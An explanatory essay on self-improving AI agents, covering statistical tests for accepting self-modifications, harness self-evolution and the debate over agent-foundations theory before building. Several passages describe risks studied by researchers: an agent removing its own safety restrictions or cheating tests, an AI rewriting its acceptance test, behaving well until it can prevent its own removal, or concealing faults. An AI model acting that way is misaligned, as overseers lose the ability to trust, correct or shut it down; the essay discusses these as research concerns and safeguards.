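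Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its descendants solve 60 of 200, while agent B solves 40 of 100 and its descendants solve 110 of 200. A has the higher individual score, but B's clade (B and its descendants) has solved 50% of its tasks, compared with 37% for A's. B therefore looks like the better agent to develop further.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the program draws a random success rate for each clade from a range that fits the clade's results so far, and uses these draws to choose which agent to modify next. A clade with few results has a wide range, so the program sometimes draws a high rate for it and tries it again.

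Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true long-term value of every clade could simulate a Gödel machine. This is plausible because the Gödel machine's target theorem also compares the futures that different rewrites would lead to. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the actual program has to estimate it from the ones it has already tested. Their proof therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular rewrite is an improvement.

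### An error budget for the whole series

An archive can hold bad agents without much risk. But an AI that replaces itself with each higher-scoring version will eventually accept one that scored higher only by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to limit the chance that this ever happens.

They compare versions by their average score on a fixed distribution of tasks. A *false acceptance* occurs when the system adopts a candidate whose true average is no higher than that of the current version. On attempt k, the test may make this mistake with a probability of at most αₖ, and these allowances must add up to no more than a total budget. For a budget of 5%, one suitable choice is

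αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

because ½ + ⅙ + 1⁄12 + … = 1. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. The chance of ever making a false acceptance is therefore at most 5%, even if the attempts never end.

This gives engineers a way to make the risks shrink, which was missing from the reply to Yudkowsky in 2013. They demand stronger evidence at each attempt. For one standard test, a sufficient number of comparisons between the candidate and the current version is any n for which

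n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

where μ is the candidate's true advantage and β is the acceptable chance of overlooking it. If β is 10%, the formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Attempt | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Comparisons if the gain is 10 points | Comparisons if the gain is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 2,400 | 236,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 3,700 | 368,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6,300 | 631,000 |
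| 1 billion | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 13,400 | 1,340,000 |

The billionth attempt needs less than six times as many comparisons as the first, but detecting an improvement one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. A long series of attempts therefore becomes demanding to test mainly when the remaining improvements are small.

Wu and colleagues also describe a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets half of their money on the candidate at every task. The money grows by half if only the candidate succeeds, halves if only the current version succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. When the candidate is no better than the current version, the gambler's expected money never rises, so the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most one in 40. On the first attempt, where the allowance is 2.5%, the test can therefore accept the candidate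 once the money reaches $40, which takes ten wins if there are no losses.

The gambler's money is a *supermartingale*, which is related to the process Steinhardt had suggested. His process was supposed to track how safe the AI is, but nobody knew how to measure that. The gambler's money instead tracks the evidence that one version scores higher than another, which a program can calculate.

Wu and colleagues tried a fixed-length test on a small image classifier. The first candidate was right in 3,941 comparisons where the current version was wrong, and wrong in 954 where the current version was right, so the system adopted it. A second candidate, trained from the first, looked slightly better in development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it. It was only 0.04 percentage points better on separate images, so rejecting it sacrificed very little accuracy.

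Another experiment simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. When a change only had to pass a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of the series included at least one false acceptance. The budgeted test made none, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler test that allowed a 5% chance of error each time also made none, with fewer comparisons than the budgeted test. In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of series with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and the systems ended up performing slightly worse because they also rejected useful changes. The budget should matter more in much longer series, where the simpler test has no overall limit on its errors, but these experiments don't show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

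### When conditions change

The guarantee holds only if the tasks in each test are a fair sample of the tasks that matter and the scoring rule stays the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the tasks change, engineers need a new argument that their samples are valid. Dividing time into periods and giving each its own budget doesn't provide that argument, so Yudkowsky's objection still stands on this point.

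Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, partly answer it. A *harness* is the code, tools and instructions around a language model, which is also what the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites. The version of their theory for changing conditions adds up the gains that tests have established, then subtracts an amount based on how far the distribution of tasks has moved. If the tasks change only slightly, some of the guarantee survives. But engineers need a limit on the change, and they can't get one by sampling tasks that nobody has encountered yet.

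Cai and colleagues mainly study a more ordinary problem, which is that fixing an agent's failures can spoil what it already does well. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a change raises its average score on those tasks by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to its overall average. Suppose also that its scores on the other tasks change by 0.05 on average, counting rises and falls alike. Even if all of those scores fell, the loss would be 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the overall average rises by at least 0.05.

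The same change is harder to justify for a better agent. If the agent fails only 10% of its tasks, the gain is 0.02 and the possible loss is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The change may well be an improvement, but this evidence can't establish it. Cai and colleagues show that their first acceptance rule can therefore improve an agent only up to a certain score. If the allowed change on the old tasks is 0.05 and measurement error adds another 0.02, no further improvement to this agent can pass the rule once its average score reaches 0.935. A rule based on a candidate's measured losses, instead of the worst case, can allow improvements beyond that score. They also construct an extreme form of the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found, in which an agent makes a successful first update and can then never produce another change that qualifies.

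Wu and colleagues prove another limit, on how many changes the system can expect to accept. Suppose the evidence from any one test is never more than B times as likely as it would be if the candidate were no better. The chance of accepting the candidate on attempt k is then at most B × αₖ, so the expected number of acceptances over all attempts is at most B times the total budget. If B is 1,000 and the budget is 5%, that is at most 50 changes, even if the system tries forever. To keep improving indefinitely, it would need tests that can provide ever stronger evidence, or a justified way of reusing old evidence.

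All these guarantees concern average scores. Suppose a new version of the chemical plant's AI does better on ordinary days, but closes every relief valve once in ten million operations. It could easily pass, because a fault this rare barely affects the average and would probably never appear in the tests. Engineers can give such an accident a very low score, but that only helps if the tests include the situation that causes it. Wu and colleagues say that their result does not limit the risk of catastrophic losses. So a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't raise the average is very different from the 1% chance of disaster in Yudkowsky's calculation.

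### Keeping the test out of the system's reach

Recent designs protect the test by restricting what the system can rewrite. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) leaves the main language model unchanged and allows changes only to the harness and a small add-on that steers the model. Each change must pass a statistical test within a fixed error budget. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. The choice of model made more difference than the additions. Wu and colleagues note that Sengupta has not proved that the combination is safe when the system's own changes alter the data it learns from.

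*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) identifies two risks in letting an agent edit its harness. The agent might remove safety restrictions, or get answers during a test without doing the task. The researchers therefore kept all safeguards where the agent couldn't edit them, scanned its records for cheating, and recommend that people review the new code before using it.

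Developers can also limit the damage from a bad change that passes testing. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a harness suited to programming competitions may fail at repairing a large project, and recommends trying changes on a small scale first and keeping a way to reverse them. MOSS, a system described by Cai and colleagues, requires the user's approval for each update and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. These precautions suit software whose mistakes people can notice and undo, but they would be less useful against an AI that behaved well until it could prevent its own removal.

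Other researchers are letting systems rewrite more of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change how it chose which earlier versions to modify or how it generated instructions for improving them. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the improvement procedure editable, so that a system can get better at improving itself on tasks other than programming. Whether engineers can trust the result depends partly on whether the system can also change the acceptance test.

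Suppose the plant's AI proposes a faster acceptance test. Even if the old and new tests agree on a thousand past changes, they might disagree on the next one, especially if the AI designed that change using methods the engineers don't understand. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the testing system, because approval under the old rules doesn't justify new rules. The argument would have to show why a version that passes the new test really is better, just as the proof-based AI had to show why an act that its successor proves safe really is safe. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the test fixed, but they then need a test that still works for systems much more capable than the ones they designed it for.

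## Whether foundational theory should come before building

Engineers might learn how to test very capable systems by building less capable ones and studying their failures, or they might need a theory first because a sufficiently capable system could do too much harm the first time it fails. Machine learning researchers publicly debated a milder version of this question in 2017.

### Alchemy and the steam engine

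That December, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. Synced (2017) reported that he told the audience, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He meant that researchers relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood. Alchemists made real discoveries, however, and Quanta Magazine (2021) describes alchemy as a useful and perhaps even necessary precursor to chemistry.

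Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, found Ali Rahimi's claim that machine learning had become "alchemy" both insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the computer preceded computer science. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have practical importance.

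LeCun also thought demanding theory first had already done harm. Researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years because no theorem guaranteed that training one would reach a good solution. They favored methods that had such guarantees, although networks often worked better. He compared this to looking for your car keys under a streetlight when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

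Rahimi conceded in *Response to Yann LeCun* that alchemical methods were important and that "math for math's sake" wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what experienced builders already knew. He wasn't asking anyone to finish a theory before building, so the exchange supports the foundations view less than the word "alchemy" suggests.

LeCun's history also depends on which theory one has in mind. Radio came before information theory, but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which predicted radio waves. In 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, Alan Turing worked out limits on what any computer could do. The researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert similarly objects in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* that the engineering LeCun describes rested on natural science. The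 steam engine is LeCun's best example, because Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics.

### A rocket without a theory of gravity

MIRI offered a rival analogy in its dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, set in a world with airplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can steer along the way, and that Beth should be testing fins with airplane engineers.

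"The Rocket Alignment Problem" is a fictional dialogue that uses a rocketry problem to stand for MIRI's work on agents that approve successors like themselves. Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth knows this, but she thinks anyone who understood how to land on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

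Newton's physics supplies the answer Beth lacks. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius, the ball needs a speed of

v = √(gR) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 meters per second.

At that speed, the ball falls about 4.9 meters in the first second. The Earth's surface curves away by about the same amount over the distance the ball travels in that second, so the ball gets no closer to the ground. The calculation ignores air and mountains, but engineers can use the theory behind it to plan a real flight to the Moon.

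Alfonso suspects that Beth wants mathematical certainty, even though real conditions, such as rain, are unpredictable. She answers that she is trying to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%. If she could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers might be able to get a real one there by adding steering jets. This is a good reply to people who dismiss work on the Löbian obstacle because no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do.

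But MIRI's readers already know that gravity has a simple theory and that studying the cannonball leads to it. Beth doesn't know this, and she admits that her problem may turn out not to matter. The dialogue explains why a sensible person might study an idealized problem, but it provides no evidence that MIRI chose the right problems.

### What made early failures affordable

Early steam engine builders could learn from their mistakes because they noticed them, society survived them, and engineers could try again. A stalled engine obviously needed repair. In 1865, a boiler explosion aboard the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people, but the damage was confined to one boat, and engineers elsewhere could build safer boilers.

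Rocket engineers had theory to guide them, but they also needed some failures. NASA's engineers knew Newton's laws, yet their first six Ranger probes failed between 1961 and 1964, and one missed the Moon by more than 30,000 kilometers. None carried a crew, and the seventh succeeded. After a SpaceX rocket blew up in 2023, Zvi (2023) noted in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* that it had damaged property but apparently hurt nobody, and that the company would repair the launch pad and try again.

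Building before theory is riskier with codes than with boilers, because people usually notice a faulty boiler but may never find out that their code is faulty. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a comment on the alchemy exchange, compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. German forces relied on the Enigma machine for much of the Second World War while the Allies read many of their messages, and years of apparently successful use did not reveal the weakness to them. Theory can help because it covers attacks that nobody has noticed. Claude Shannon proved that if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never used again, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message's contents.

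People can notice and fix most faults in today's chatbots. If a model invents a legal case, a lawyer can find the error by looking up the case, and the developers can retrain the model. Yudkowsky is worried about an AI that conceals a fault, does damage everywhere at once and prevents anyone from correcting it. None of LeCun's examples has all these features, so they give little reason to expect that building before developing a theory would work for such an AI. They also don't show that MIRI's theory would work.

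### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, tried to estimate how much that theory would help. He assessed what MIRI called *highly reliable agent design*, which includes the work on decision theory, logical induction and trust in successors. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes it as finding designs that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined.

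In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey explains that he and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. They weren't satisfied with the detailed versions and fell back on a simple one. Their simple case is that people may be unable to intervene once some advanced systems become capable enough, and that designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes. Even minor mistakes could be catastrophic, so designers should understand what they are doing first.

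Dewey accepted much of this, including that existing theories were unsatisfactory. He mainly doubted that a better theory of this kind would apply to the systems people built. He couldn't find a case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it had inspired them, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that.

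He also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. His organization had asked seven professors and a graduate student to review some of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. He treated this evidence cautiously because he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance that most philosophers had overlooked.

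Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance if they also pursued other approaches. He still favored funding some of the work, since few others would, and wanted researchers to keep looking for evidence that the theory applied. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favorably.

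Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he didn't expect AI code to be free of bugs or proved safe. He worried about early choices that look small and are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the beginning. A program that copies text until it finds the zero can run past the space reserved for it, and attackers have exploited this for decades. The example shows that an early choice can do lasting damage, but the designers of C didn't need a deep theory to choose differently, because storing the length was a simple alternative.

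Dewey thought that if advanced AI came soon, it would probably resemble the machine learning of his day, which would make MIRI's formalisms harder to apply. The strongest systems are now trained networks, which supports this argument.

### Whether rationality has a simple theory

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a deeper doubt by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define an object's momentum as its mass times its velocity, and prove things about it. Biologists can't explain much without fitness, but they have no simple formula for it, because an organism's fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. He called the opposite view, that intelligence is more like momentum, "realism about rationality". People who hold that view would naturally look for one ideal decision theory,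 or one correct credence for any given evidence.

A commenter defended that expectation with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets move in circles, and the other insists that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about the circles, but its successors discover how planets move. Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to describe mathematically, and that someone who wanted to know why some companies succeed would do better to run experiments than to write increasingly elegant equations.

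Another participant doubted that the disagreement mattered so much, and did not expect to value MIRI's research much less after giving up realism about rationality. One reason could be that a concept can be useful without a formula. Biologists who distinguish fitness from survival, for example, can explain why peacocks have tails that make them easier to catch, since the tails also attract mates. Similarly, distinguishing what an agent can prove from what is true might help engineers even if nobody ever writes down a complete theory of agents. Ngo says he now accepts something very close to the view he criticized.

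Supporters and critics also disagree about how to judge such a theory. In a comment to Ngo in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky said Ngo might be wrong to put probability theory in the same category as Newtonian gravity. People expect a theory of gravity to make bold predictions that observers can check, but they don't judge probability theory mainly by such predictions.

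In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wrote that he found it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his work. An anonymous critic answered that experiments show whether a mathematical framework describes anything real, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful but forget the much larger amount that didn't. The critic added that researchers could test theories of agency on people and current AI models, and asked why anyone should trust a theory that didn't apply to either. A commenter called aysja replied that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that thought experiments and mathematics had produced Turing machines and much of Einstein's physics. The critic answered that scientists had then tested the physics.

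Both sides are partly right about the Löbian obstacle. No experiment could refute Löb's theorem, but the theorem can't establish that a real self-improving AI would run into the obstacle, because that is a prediction about machines.

### Christiano's alternative

Dewey's estimate fell from 20% to 10% mainly because of an alternative he took from Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that developers might reach very capable AI by scaling up existing methods, so researchers should learn how to align such systems. One approach was to train a system to reason in ways that people would demonstrate or approve of. Christiano didn't think the system would need a perfect model of human wishes, because even a vague understanding of people would be enough to work out that they don't want to be killed, and a system that was roughly right could ask about the rest.

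In the discussion of Dewey's review, a commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticize because he was already writing code. He also expected MIRI to run into many of the same difficulties. For example, a logical inductor can be unreliable in much the same ways as a trained network, and MIRI would need to solve that too.

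Dewey hoped that if people approved every step of a system's reasoning, it could hardly reach a disastrous decision. This assumes that the steps people see are the ones that produce the decision, and that people can recognize a bad step. The second assumption matters because, as the impossibility theorem about latent knowledge shows, a system trained on approval may learn to give whatever answers its evaluators would accept. Christiano's approach lets researchers experiment on real systems, but they still need to know what those systems believe.

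In the 2013 discussion between Steinhardt and Yudkowsky, Steinhardt expected researchers to solve most of MIRI's problems as a side effect of building any advanced AI. Christiano thought it quite likely that the results would prove either necessary for every AI or useless for every AI. Even so, he had never thought foundational ideas were useless, and he thought finding the important ones early would give people more time to understand what they were about to build. He doubted that an AI would often prove interesting statements in its ordinary thinking, but he considered a notion of truth useful for anyone who wants to think about thinking. This view supports Yudkowsky's argument about the isolated AI, but it doesn't require the AI to act only on proofs or builders to wait for a theory.

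### Unneeded, or too late

MIRI eventually stopped prioritizing the theory. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Later that year its agent foundations researchers left to continue their work independently.

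MIRI still disagreed with LeCun. Builders can carry on without a theory if they don't need one, but if they need one and can't finish it in time, they have a reason to stop building until it is finished. The history of the steam engine is evidence only about whether they need a theory. Faster progress in AI makes them less likely to finish the theory in time, but doesn't make it less necessary.

People who expect alignment to be easier than MIRI does may still worry about running out of time. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with earlier projects by person-years of effort, and suggests that AI safety is harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo program. It roughly estimates that the work is 10% to 20% complete and that researchers are not on track to finish before superintelligence arrives. These are one person's rough guesses, and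 a person-year of theory may achieve much more or less than a person-year of building rockets.

Ngo thinks that practical alignment research has left less time for theory. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers who worked on systems like those already being built played a major role in making AI more capable, and so helped the leading companies move faster in the name of safety. But his argument doesn't show that agent foundations would have produced a usable theory if more people had worked on it.

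Some researchers are still trying to develop foundational theory. Demski is working on trust between agents, and *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes Dovetail, a group that uses foundational mathematics to study the nature of AI agents. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, one researcher writes that an additional person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by working on theory. The researcher works on theory anyway because their talents lie there, and hopes that others will take care of policy.
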